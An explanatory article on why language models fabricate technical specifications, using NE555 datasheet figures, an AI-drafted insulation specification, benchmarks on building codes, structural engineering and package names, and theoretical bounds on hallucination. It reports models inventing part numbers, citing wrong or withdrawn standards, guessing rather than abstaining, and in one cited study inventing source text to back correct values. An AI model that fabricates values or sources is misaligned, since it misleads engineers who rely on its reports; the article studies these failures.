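# Why language models fabricate technical specifications and how grounding changes it

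## What a technical specification contains and how a model's answer can be wrong

A technical specification is a checkable detail about a product or procedure, such as a part number, a voltage limit, an insulation thickness or a clause of a standard. Engineers traditionally get these details from manufacturers' datasheets and published standards. They now also ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and sometimes get a precise answer that is false. Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its source does not support. A fabrication is a hallucination in which the model invents a detail, such as a part number that no manufacturer ever issued.

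### Datasheets and standards

A datasheet is a manufacturer's description of what a component does and within what limits. Texas Instruments' *xx555 Precision Timers*, which dates from 1973 and reached revision K in March 2026, covers four closely related chips, including the NE555, that produce time delays and repeating pulses.

One line of that datasheet contains nearly everything a specification needs. With a 15 V supply, the output low, no load and the air at 25°C, the NE555 draws a supply current of 10 mA typically and 15 mA at most. The identifier is NE555, the values are 10 and 15, the unit is the milliampere, and the supply voltage, output state, load and temperature are the operating conditions. With a 5 V supply the figures drop to 3 and 6 mA, so nobody can check the claim "the NE555 draws 10 mA" without knowing the conditions. A specification also needs the datasheet's revision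 letter, here K, because manufacturers change their figures.

"NE555" identifies a device, but a buyer needs a longer order code that also specifies the package and how the parts are shipped. For the related NA555, Texas Instruments lists the order code NA555DR as active and NA555D as obsolete.

The datasheet also has two sets of limits, and people confuse them all the time.

| | Absolute maximum | Recommended operating range |
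|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage, NE555 | 18 V | 4.5 to 16 V |
| Supply voltage, SE555 | 18 V | 4.5 to 18 V |
| Output current, both | ±225 mA | ±200 mA |

An absolute maximum rating is the limit beyond which a chip may suffer permanent damage. For the NE555's supply voltage, that limit is 18 V, but the highest voltage to design for is 16 V. Texas Instruments warns that between the two limits, the device may not be fully functional and its life may be shorter. A model that answers 18 V is therefore correct if the user asked what supply voltage risks destroying the chip, but wrong if the user asked for the highest voltage to design for.

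A technical standard sets specifications for a whole class of products or procedures, whereas a datasheet covers one maker's part. *Machine-interpretable Engineering Design Standards for Valve Specification* (2025) explains that professional societies, trade groups, insurers and government agencies write standards. A single standard can cost over $100, and buyers are not allowed to copy it on paper or digitally. Standards are often voluntary at first. ASHRAE (2022), the American society of heating and cooling engineers, notes in an addendum to its building energy standard, 90.1, that compliance is voluntary until a jurisdiction makes it mandatory by law.

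ASTM's *Standard Specification for Preformed Flexible Elastomeric Cellular Thermal Insulation* (2023) shows how much information a standard's name and numbers contain. ASTM is a large American standards body, and the material is the black rubbery foam on refrigerant and chilled-water pipes. The designation is C534/C534M-23, and the 23 is the year of the last revision. For the ordinary commercial grade, ASTM caps thermal conductivity at 0.040 W/m·K at a mean temperature of 24°C, or 0.28 Btu·in/h·ft²·°F at 75°F. ASTM tells users to stay within one system of units, because the paired values may not be exact equivalents and mixing them can put a product out of conformance.

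### How a model arrives at a value

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. After the words "the maximum supply voltage of the NE555 is", both "16" and "18" are reasonable continuations, since both figures appear beside "supply voltage" in the datasheet. This procedure does not include checking the datasheet to see which figure fits the question.

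Recall from weights means answering without a document or tool. The weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and they store whatever the model retains of a datasheet. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each answer had the requested format, so someone who asked only once would have seen no sign that it was wrong.

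Grounding makes a model's answer depend on an external source that a person can inspect. *Semantics Over Syntax*, a 2026 paper on security flaws in 5G modems, describes a strict version in which a model extracted rules from a telecom standard. The researchers gave the model only a relevant excerpt for each rule, required a citation for every rule it proposed, and told it to return a fixed "no rule" reply where the text offered no support. They used conventional code instead of the model to read numeric ranges directly from the standard.

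Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way to ground answers at scale. A search system finds passages that look relevant to the question and puts them in the model's input before it answers. For the timer, the system could search a company's library of datasheets and return the page of recommended operating conditions. The answer then depends on whether the search found the right page for the right chip.

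With tool use, the model itself makes the calls to search the web, open a PDF, query a parts database or run a calculation. If the first page covers a different variant, the model can search again, which a system that retrieves only once before answering cannot do.

Abstention means declining to give a value, for instance by replying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, also recognises partial abstention, where a model replies that it cannot answer but then suggests an answer anyway. This is a problem in engineering because someone may copy the number without the caveat. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, does not count a reply as abstention if it answers the question as written without expressing enough doubt.

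A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it attaches 90% confidence to each of a hundred ratings, about ninety of them should be right. A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. If it is right half the time and reports 50% confidence, an engineer can at least tell that its values need checking.

### The ways an answer can be wrong

"Wrong" covers several different failures, and they call for different checks.

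- **An identifier that does not exist.** *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models programming tasks built around things that do not exist, including made-up software packages, and the models usually treated the packages as real. The timer offers a hardware equivalent. "NE555FK" joins a genuine device name to a genuine package code, but Texas Instruments lists the FK package only for the SE555.
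- **A real identifier applied to the wrong thing.** The datasheet for the NE555 is document SLFS022. A model that cited SLFS078 would be pointing to a real Texas Instruments datasheet, for a different timer.
- **A wrong value.** This includes correct digits with the wrong unit. "0.28 W/m·K" as the conductivity limit for the foam takes its digits from ASTM's inch-pound column and its unit from the metric one, and is seven times too high.
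- **A right value with the wrong condition or product variant.** An operating limit of 18 V for the NE555 is both at once: 18 V is its absolute maximum, and it is also the operating limit of the SE555. Similar names make this worse. Texas Instruments' *TLC555-Q1* (2026) describes another 555 timer with the same 18 V absolute maximum, but its output can source no more than 15 mA. The NE555's 200 mA would be more than thirteen times too much.
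- **A superseded edition.** Texas Instruments' *NA555, NE555, SA555, SE555 Precision Timers* (2008), an earlier revision of the same datasheet, gives a thermal resistance of 97°C per watt for the small surface-mount package. Revision K gives 125.4. For a chip that dissipates half a watt, the old figure predicts a temperature rise of about 49°C and the new one about 63°C.

A search for a nonexistent part number usually returns nothing, so the first failure is often the easiest to catch. The last two are harder to catch because the number does appear in a real datasheet, so a quick look seems to confirm it. Even a deliberate check can miss that an edition is out of date. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) includes a log of its own reference checks. A check in August 2026 confirmed the title details and document link of the standard IEEE 1012-2016 but missed that a 2024 edition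 had already replaced it.

Official documents also contain errors. In revision K of the datasheet, the heading over the 125.4 figure reads "NA556, NE556", while the rest of the document has NA555 and NE555. This is presumably a misprint, but a system that matches part numbers exactly could fail to find the value.

### An AI-written insulation specification

In construction, "specification" also means the whole document that tells a contractor what to install, and one such document can contain several of these errors. The National Insulation Association (NIA), a US trade body, published an example in the June 2026 issue of its magazine. The article, NIA's *Bad Specs*, starts with a request to an unnamed AI tool for an insulation specification for a chilled-water system running at 44°F in a conditioned interior space. The prompt asked for the material, the applicable ASTM standards, the thickness,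 the vapor retarder and the jacketing. A vapor retarder matters on cold pipes because without one, moisture from the air passes through the insulation and condenses on the metal.

The tool specified flexible elastomeric foam to ASTM C534-19, 1 inch thick on all pipes up to 4 inches, with a factory-applied vapor retarder "per ASTM C921" and a jacket to the same standard. It reads like an engineer's work. Members of the association's technical committee then reviewed it. One condensed response from one tool can't show how often such errors occur, but it is worth examining closely, partly because the reviewers also made mistakes.

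The reviewers' sharpest criticism is of the C921 citation, which they call a hallucinated misapplication of a real standard number. They object that C921 governs the properties of jacketing materials and does not set vapor retarder criteria for elastomeric foam. They are right about the foam, whose own permeability limit is in C534, but too harsh about the jacket. C921, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Determining the Properties of Jacketing Materials for Thermal Insulation* (2015), expressly covers jackets "applied as vapor retarders" and includes permeance, the rate at which water vapor passes through, among the properties it deals with.

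A bigger problem with C921, which the article does not mention, is that ASTM withdrew the standard in September 2021, without replacement, because industry made little use of it. The current edition of C1136, ASTM's *Standard Specification for Flexible, Low Permeance Vapor Retarders for Thermal Insulation* (2021), would have suited the vapor retarder better. Whichever standard applies, the reviewers are right that the tool gave no maximum permeance (they put the typical figure for cold service at 0.02 perms), so nobody could check a submitted product against the requirement.

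For fluids between 40 and 60°F, the table in ASHRAE's addendum requires half an inch of insulation on pipes smaller than 1½ inches and 1 inch on anything larger. The tool's single thickness of 1 inch therefore meets the minimum at every size the table covers. The table doesn't support the reviewers' claims that ASHRAE 90.1 may require considerably more than 1 inch to prevent condensation, and that a flat 1-inch rule can lead to an installation that breaks the code. However, the table applies to insulation with a conductivity of 0.21 to 0.27, and C534 allows foam with a conductivity of up to 0.28. Foam at that limit would need slightly more than 1 inch on the larger pipes.

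ASHRAE states that these thicknesses reflect energy efficiency only, and that preventing surface condensation sometimes requires more insulation. NIA's *ASHRAE Standard 90.1-2010 Increases Minimum Pipe Insulation Thicknesses* (2010) noted that 1 inch was enough on chilled-water lines for energy purposes, but that condensation control often requires more, particularly where pipes run through unconditioned spaces. The tool's 1 inch is therefore best described as a right value with the wrong condition. It satisfies the energy table, but whether it keeps the pipe dry depends on the room's humidity and temperature. The prompt gave neither, and the tool's answer did not raise the issue.

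The foam citation is outdated and incomplete. C534-19 was a real edition, but ASTM's 2020 edition replaced it, and the current edition is C534/C534M-26. The tool also left out the type and grade, which ASTM requires in every reference to the standard. The expert reviewers noticed the missing type, but they wrote that a specification for pipes should require Type II, which they mistakenly described as the tubular form. In both the 2020 and 2023 texts, Type I is tubular and Type II is sheet, so an engineer who used their correction would have specified flat sheet for the pipes.

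## How often models get engineering specifics wrong

Measuring how often models make such errors requires many questions with known answers. The measured error rate depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions and mark the answers. Studies cover building codes, structural design, circuit boards and software, and mostly test what models recall from their weights.

### Fire safety rules in Hong Kong

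Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code for buildings. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and two architects and a fire engineer, all registered in Hong Kong, checked and corrected them. Each question had two reviewers and was kept only if both considered it valid. This left 400 multiple-choice questions and 100 open ones.

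One open-ended question is whether a restaurant for about 80 people can have a main exit door that swings inward. It can't, because a door serving more than 30 people has to open in the direction of escape. A multiple-choice question is about what to do when an escape route runs through a locked storeroom containing paper and solvents. Someone who had never seen the Hong Kong code could probably get both right, so the scores partly reflect general knowledge of fire safety.

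On multiple-choice questions, when the prompt named the code, the proprietary models scored between 79.5% (Qwen Plus) and 90% (Grok-4). The open models scored between 66% and 79%. Grok-4 may have searched the web, so its score may not measure recall from its weights. Gemini 3 Flash scored second highest, at 89.25% with its thinking mode on.

These scores make the models look more dependable than they would be in ordinary use. With four options, random guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right, and a model can't invent a value when it has to choose from a list. The format can catch a wrong value or a missed condition only if the question writer included that mistake among the options.

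The open questions are closer to what an engineer would type. Practising architects and fire engineers rated answers from five configurations without knowing which model wrote each one. The researchers dropped 32 questions on which the experts disagreed widely and kept 68.

| Model | Multiple choice, code named | Multiple choice, code not named | Expert accuracy score | Expert clarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
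| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 81.25% | 65.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 89.25% | 86% | 64.1 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 85.75% | 61.9 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 78.75% | 57.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.5% | 73% | 57.4 | 67.2 |

The expert accuracy scores are easy to misread. A score of 65.9 does not mean that 65.9% of the answers were right. Raters placed each answer in a category, and each category carried a fixed score:

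- fully accurate: 100
- small inaccuracies: 90
- a real but irrelevant clause: 80
- critical information missing: 60
- hallucinated or fabricated content: 30
- a fundamental misunderstanding of the rule: 0

An average of 65 could therefore come from a model that answers perfectly half the time and fabricates the other half, or from one that leaves out something critical in seven answers out of eight and gets the eighth completely right. An engineer would want to treat those two models very differently. Qiu and colleagues report that most answers fell into the categories scoring 80 or below, but not how many contained fabrications. Since an answer with a fabrication loses 70 points, at most about half of Claude Opus 4.5's ratings could be for fabrications, and the real share may be far smaller.

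The scale's penalty for misapplied identifiers is also small. An answer that cites a real clause unrelated to the question loses only 20 points, even though a contractor who follows that clause may build the wrong thing.

Some of the lost points may come from the test itself. The prompt asked for concise answers and the researchers capped their length, which could have led models to leave out details the raters considered critical. Some raters also became more sceptical once they knew an AI had written the text. The raters agreed only moderately with each other, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.54 (1 means perfect agreement). Even Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret the same provision in different ways.

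All five configurations scored higher for clarity than for accuracy, so clear writing is poor evidence that an answer is correct. The researchers also computed several measures of how closely each answer's text matched the reference answer, but none correlated significantly with the experts' accuracy scores. This is unsurprising for specifications, since an answer with the wrong door width shares nearly all its words with the right answer.

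#### Naming the jurisdiction and thinking for longer

The researchers ran the multiple-choice questions a second time with a prompt that did not mention Hong Kong or its code, an omission they expect to be common in real use. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 14 configurations (two models ran both with and without thinking mode), stayed the same in one and rose in one. The average loss was about 2.5 percentage points, or ten questions out of 400. Grok-4 lost the most, 6.25 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.75.

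The fuller prompt named both the place and the document, so the experiment can't show which one helped. In practice, an engineer can type both.

Thinking mode, in which a model generates intermediate reasoning before its answer, made less difference. When the prompt named the code, Gemini 3 Flash answered three more questions correctly out of 400, and DeepSeek answered eleven more. When the prompt didn't name the code, each model answered one more correctly. DeepSeek's average response time rose from 7 seconds to 68 on the prompts that named the code. My best guess is that extra reasoning can't help a model recall a clause it didn't learn in training.

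### Tables in building codes

*AECBench* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and two versions of DeepSeek, on 4,800 questions about architecture, engineering and construction in China. The questions covered 23 tasks. Engineers wrote most of them from building codes and internal documents and took others from licensing exams. A mid-level engineer and then a senior expert reviewed each question. Each prompt included one worked example.

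One task tests fairly directly whether models can match rules to identifiers. The model receives an exact excerpt from a building code and picks its source from four options. The nine models averaged 74%, ranging from 64% for o3-mini to 87% for DeepSeek-R1. Every model scored at least 95% on matching a definition to a technical term. The models knew the field's vocabulary but were much less reliable about which document a rule belonged to, which could lead them to write a fluent specification with the wrong standard number.

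The models did worse on tables. They averaged 69% on questions about written provisions, whether they had to interpret a rule or use it to make a design decision. On the equivalent questions about tables, they averaged 45% for interpretation and 41% for design decisions. The researchers then repeated the table questions with the relevant material in the prompt.

| Task | No table supplied | Table converted automatically to HTML | Entries described in words by experts |
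|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret a table | 45% | 73% | 99% |
| Make a design decision from a table | 41% | 68% | 87% |

The scores without the table overstate what models know, because all these questions have four options and some guesses will be right. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its score is *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*). A score of 45% then implies that *k* is about 27%, compared with about 58% for the questions on interpreting written provisions. This correction is rough, because a model may be able to rule out some options without knowing the answer.

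In a published example of these errors, a model had to choose the minimum concrete cover, the layer of concrete that protects steel reinforcement, for a beam in a particular environment with concrete of grade C25 or lower. The table gives 35 mm, but a note underneath adds 5 mm for concrete that weak, so the answer is 40 mm. The model chose 30 mm without the table and 40 mm when given its content.

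A model that recalled the row but not the note would have chosen 35 mm, which was also among the options. That is a right value with the wrong condition, as described in the previous section. The accuracy figures count both this error and a baseless number as wrong, so they don't show which was more common.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had not properly learned the contents of the tables. The jump to 99% supports this, because it shows that the models understood the questions. However, the experts' descriptions left the models much less to work out. For the beam, the description stated the 35 mm figure and the 5 mm addition, so the model only had to add them. The automatic conversion is closer to what a company could do with thousands of tables, and it often garbled complex layouts with merged cells.

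The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of a table's layout. Questions about tables may ask for exact numbers more often than questions about prose do, and numbers may be harder to recall wherever they appear.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did considerably better on tables than DeepSeek-V3, which has nearly the same architecture and size. R1 scored 63% against V3's 52% on interpretation and 54% against 33% on design decisions. In Hong Kong, by contrast, thinking mode had a small effect. The researchers there switched thinking on and off through a setting, whereas the two DeepSeek models were trained differently, so R1's advantage may not come from longer reasoning alone.

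In another example from the benchmark, a model correctly answered 6 degrees when asked directly for the seismic design intensity of a district in Wuhan. When it had to write a structural design report for a building in the same district, it put 7 degrees. A model that answers a few quick test questions correctly may therefore still get the same values wrong in a longer document.

The models did badly at writing structural design reports, and none scored above 45 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1 graded the reports using criteria written by experts, but the researchers found that models tended to score bad documents too high and good ones too low, so the exact scores are less reliable than those from the multiple-choice tasks.

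### Structural calculations

Expert comments on full answers can show where an error began, which an accuracy percentage can't. Campbell, Phillips and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Evaluation of Current Generative AI Chatbots for Their Use in Structural Engineering*, put 60 questions to five free chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, in versions from around 2024, and SE GPT, a tool from an American association of structural engineers. Half the questions came from another chatbot and the rest from students and practising engineers. Three engineers graded the answers, two of them without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

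The share of answers that graders rated fully accurate ranged from 43% for SE GPT to 68% for Claude. They rated 17 to 22% inaccurate and the rest "mixed", a category that included correct equations in an unreadable format. The graders could be strict, and gave three chatbots a mixed rating for the stiffness of steel, two of them because they left out the 29,000 ksi that American steel designers use. A 68% accuracy rating therefore doesn't mean that 32% of the answers gave false values.

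Inaccurate answers were more common on questions that required a code and a calculation. One question asked for the design strength of a standard steel column, a W14x61 with an effective height of 20 feet. The correct figure is 399 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force), and all five chatbots got it wrong.

SE GPT answered 7,156 kips, about 18 times too high. ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot all used a wrong radius of gyration, a property of the column's cross-section that engineers normally look up in the steel manual. ChatGPT also used the wrong area and the wrong equation. Gemini followed the right procedure but got a wrong number. At least three of the five failures therefore involved a wrong specification, even though the question looked like a test of calculation.

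Copilot could search the web, but it rated only 53% accurate, below ChatGPT's 62%. The researchers saw no sign that searching had helped it.

### Part numbers and software packages

None of these tests counts invented part numbers, and direct counts of invented part numbers or standard designations are hard to find. *Evaluating LLM Accuracy in Referencing Danish Building Regulations* (Lauritzen, Gade and Fauth, 2025) addresses a related problem, but only for one country's regulations.

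*PCB-QA* (Srinivasan, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing models on datasheets, but it doesn't settle how often they get specifications wrong. It consists of yes-or-no questions about circuit boards, some of them about limits in component datasheets. In one run, GPT-5.4 Nano got 40% of the datasheet questions right when given the circuit diagram but no datasheets.

The model scored worse than a coin toss would because it answered "no" to almost everything. It found only 4% of the cases where the answer was "yes", and it never said "yes" wrongly. The published figures imply that answering "no" every time would have scored about 38%. The run covered only a quarter of the full question set, and the researchers didn't rule out web search, so it can't show how well the model remembers datasheets.

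The best-measured substitute for engineering specifics is the names of software packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers often build on. Programmers install a package by typing its exact name, so the name is an identifier, much like a part number. Researchers can check hundreds of thousands of these names automatically because public registries list the packages that exist. No comparable public list covers every electronic component or standard.

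*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) is the newest large measurement of how often models invent package names. Churilov gave five models about 40,000 Python and JavaScript programming prompts each, taken from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, and collected 199,840 responses. Churilov then looked up every suspicious name in the live package registries, using two methods, and repeated the check at least 12 hours later. A name counted as invented only if the package did not exist when the model produced it.

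The share of package names that were made up ranged from 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini). Every model had a higher rate for Python than for JavaScript. Questions written by a language model led to more made-up names than questions programmers posted on Stack Overflow.

The choice of denominator can change which model looks best. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package name but the lowest per response, at 2.2%. It declined or returned no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts, and a response without packages can't contain an invented one.

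All five models invented 104 of the same package names, and 54 of those were one character away from a real name. An engineer who asks a second model to confirm an identifier could therefore get the same false answer twice.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 24.7% of the Python packages named by eight models did not exist, compared with 4.4 to 6.0% in Churilov's tests. The two studies used different models and prompts, which probably explains much of the gap. Counting rules also affect the rate, which would have been 32.3% instead of 24.7% if the researchers had counted modules that come with Python itself as nonexistent.

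Churilov had a similar problem. Earlier versions of the paper overstated the rates, at 4.6 to 6.1%, partly because they relied on old lists of packages and partly because a Python package can have one name for installation and another in code. Correcting this lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. A component checker would make the same kind of mistake if it recognised only full order codes, such as NA555DR, and rejected the genuine device name NA555.

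The wording of a request can matter more than the choice of model. In *Refusing the Impossible*, which tests models on things that don't exist, the request predicted hallucination more than twice as well as the model's identity did. Models were also about seven times more likely to fabricate details about a correctly spelled fictional package than to be misled by a typo. This suggests that an engineer is more likely to get fabricated details by asking about a plausible part number that doesn't exist than by mistyping a real one, though nobody seems to have tested this on components.

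I would not use 4 or 5% as an estimate for part numbers. Many part numbers appear in far fewer documents than popular software packages do, and manufacturers' coding schemes make it easy to invent a convincing one, as "NE555FK" showed. But an engineer often already has a part and needs only its rating, so the model has no part number to invent.

### What the tests leave open

None of these studies measures how often models give superseded values. The closest example is in the column question, where Gemini used the older symbol Fcr for a stress that the current steel manual calls Fn. The edition affected only the notation in that case, whereas it changed the value for the NE555's thermal resistance.

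Checking only the final value also misses invented sources. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes a model that gave correct component values without opening the datasheets and made up source text to go with them.

Researchers also tend to remove the questions that cause engineers the most trouble. The Hong Kong team dropped questions on which experts disagreed. In AECBench, a reviewer changed a question about earthquake rules for a university building to one about a primary school, because Chinese regulations differ on whether a university counts as a school. These changes make the tests fairer, but someone designing a university still has to deal with the ambiguity.

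Most of the tested models now have successors, and the structural engineering results come from chatbots that are two years old. Newer models may do much better on building codes, but these studies can't show by how much. For package names, results from different years can be compared. Open models averaged 21.7% invented names in the 2024 tests by Spracklen and colleagues, while the open model in Churilov's 2026 tests had a rate of 4.8%.

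The best rate barely changed, from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 to 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2026. Churilov didn't test every company's largest model, so a stronger one might have done better. However, the prompts had been public since January 2025, and if the newer models saw them in training, their rates on unfamiliar questions could be higher.

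## Why a model supplies a value it has not learned

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. During post-training, developers adjust the resulting base model to follow instructions and give more useful answers. Pretraining alone is enough to make a model fill gaps in what it has learned with plausible values. Post-training could correct this, but developers mostly judge models by tests that reward guessing.

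Even a simple question can show the effect. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave wrong answers rather than declining to answer. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and revises the 2025 preprint with the birthday example.

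### Recognising a valid statement

Suppose a model has to mark statements about a chip's supply voltage as valid or invalid. Kalai and colleagues call this the is-it-valid problem. Their main theorem is that a base model that marks such statements badly must also write false ones.

The analysis starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. The pretraining text follows a probability distribution p that contains no errors. The model's distribution, p̂, approximates p.

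Half of the marking test consists of valid texts drawn from p, and the other half of errors picked uniformly at random from E. The model accepts a text if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem is:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the marking test that it gets wrong.
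- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total probability that the training distribution gives to the same texts.

Suppose a chip has 100 plausible maximum supply voltages, of which one is right. A model that has learned nothing about the chip gives each voltage a probability of 1%. The threshold for acceptance is 1/99, slightly more than 1%, so the model rejects all 100 statements, including the true one. The true statement makes up half of the test, so rejecting it makes err_iiv 0.5. The model accepts nothing, so δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/99, or about 0.99. This is consistent with the model's actual error rate,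 since it writes a wrong voltage 99 times out of 100.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test weights errors. The model generates each false text it accepts with probability greater than 1/|E|, but that text has a probability of only 1/(2|E|) in the test. For true texts that the model rejects, the argument relies on calibration. If the model gives the rejected texts about the right total probability but gives the true ones among them too little, the remaining probability must be on false ones.

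Pretraining tends to keep δ small. It minimises cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to text that occurs. If δ were large, the model could reduce its loss just by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted texts up or down, and training would tend to find that improvement. Some direct evidence comes from a figure reprinted in the preprint, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, a type of post-training that rewards a model for good outputs. However, answering a multiple-choice question is a much narrower task than writing a rating.

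### Facts that follow no pattern

Models rarely misspell common words because spelling has patterns that they can learn from many examples. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) distinguishes such systematic facts from arbitrary ones. Anyone who has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair before, but they would need a record to know what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday.

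For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this bound, c is a question, E_c is the set of plausible wrong answers to it, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and δ again measures miscalibration. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

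Facts that appear only once in the training data matter because they indicate how much is missing from it. The method comes from Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a naturalist's sample contains many species caught only once, there are probably many more that the naturalist hasn't caught. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is roughly the share of the sample made up of species caught once. The errors in the theorem therefore come from ratings that were missing from the training data, and the model may well be able to recall a rating that appeared once.

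Suppose that the singleton rate for component ratings is 0.2 and that every question has 99 plausible wrong values. Both numbers are only illustrative.

| | One million training examples | One billion training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Subtract 2/99 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Subtract the sample-size term | 0.118 | 0.005 |
| Minimum error rate | 0.062 − δ | 0.175 − δ |

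A calibrated base model trained on a billion such examples would therefore get at least 17% of the questions wrong. The figure for a million examples is lower because the singleton rate estimates what is missing less precisely when the sample is small, so the proof has to allow more for chance. It doesn't mean that less data makes a model more accurate. Below about 390,000 examples, the bound here is negative, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

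The theorem also has an upper bound, which is close to the lower one. An efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model with an error rate of at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, which is 0.211 for a million examples and 0.198 for a billion. With a billion examples, the best possible calibrated model would therefore be wrong on between 17% and 20% of the questions.

The singleton rate is a share of examples, not of distinct ratings. At a rate of 0.2, a million examples include 200,000 ratings that appear only once. If the other 800,000 examples cover 40,000 popular ratings 20 times each, then 83% of the distinct ratings appear only once.

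The true rate for components is hard to guess. Distributors copy datasheets across many websites, but Kalai and Vempala point out that developers try to remove duplicates from training data, so a datasheet with a hundred copies online may count only once.

### Where real ratings depart from the theory

The arbitrary-facts bound assumes that all plausible values are equally likely to be the right answer, and that each answer is independent of the answers to other questions. Neither assumption holds for real ratings. The NE555, the SE555 and the TLC555-Q1 all have an absolute maximum supply voltage of 18 V, so a model that has learned two of these could guess the third. Manufacturers also favour certain numbers. One common series of resistors runs 10, 12, 15, 18, 22 and so on, which rules out most values in between.

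An educated guess therefore has much better odds than one in a hundred, and real error rates could be lower than the singleton rate suggests. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to cases like this. It adds a group of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not confirm or rule out. If each statement in the group has a probability between α and β of being true, the expected ratio of true to false statements that the model produces from the group lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). For a component family where each guess has an 80% chance of being right, the model would be expected to produce four correct ratings for every false one.

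Uzunoglu and colleagues studied scientific discovery by testing models on chemical formulas and DNA changes, where the goal is to guess correctly about something unseen. Models trained on more facts that each appeared only once in training made more correct predictions. The same guessing can therefore produce a discovery or a false rating, depending on how much can be inferred about the unknown case from the known ones.

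With components, the similarities can also mislead. A model might, for instance, give the NE555 the SE555's higher operating limit.

The theory also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, that users ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training data, and that the training data contain no errors, although real data include misprints and superseded datasheets. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail.

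The singleton rate also can't explain every fabrication. Books and articles usually appear many times online, on authors' websites and in other works' references, so the bound doesn't predict that models will invent them, yet they often do. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their example of a poor model is an older type that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, because the "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. It is therefore wrong at least half the time.

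Like book titles, and unlike most people's birthdays, the designations of standards probably appear in many documents. ASTM C534, for example, appears in catalogues, project specifications and ASTM's own listings. When a model cites the wrong standard for a vapor retarder, confusion between similar standards may therefore matter more than a shortage of examples.

### An experiment with once-seen facts

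Miao and Kearns (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025) tested the 2024 version of the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with very simple models that choose each item in a list based on the item before it. Each training fact listed a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year.

As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The rate stayed well below the share of once-seen facts, but this is consistent with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

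Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when the data contained fewer facts that appeared only once. They also tried making the models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training. This made the smaller T5 model overconfident about those examples and cut its hallucination rate by roughly 40%.

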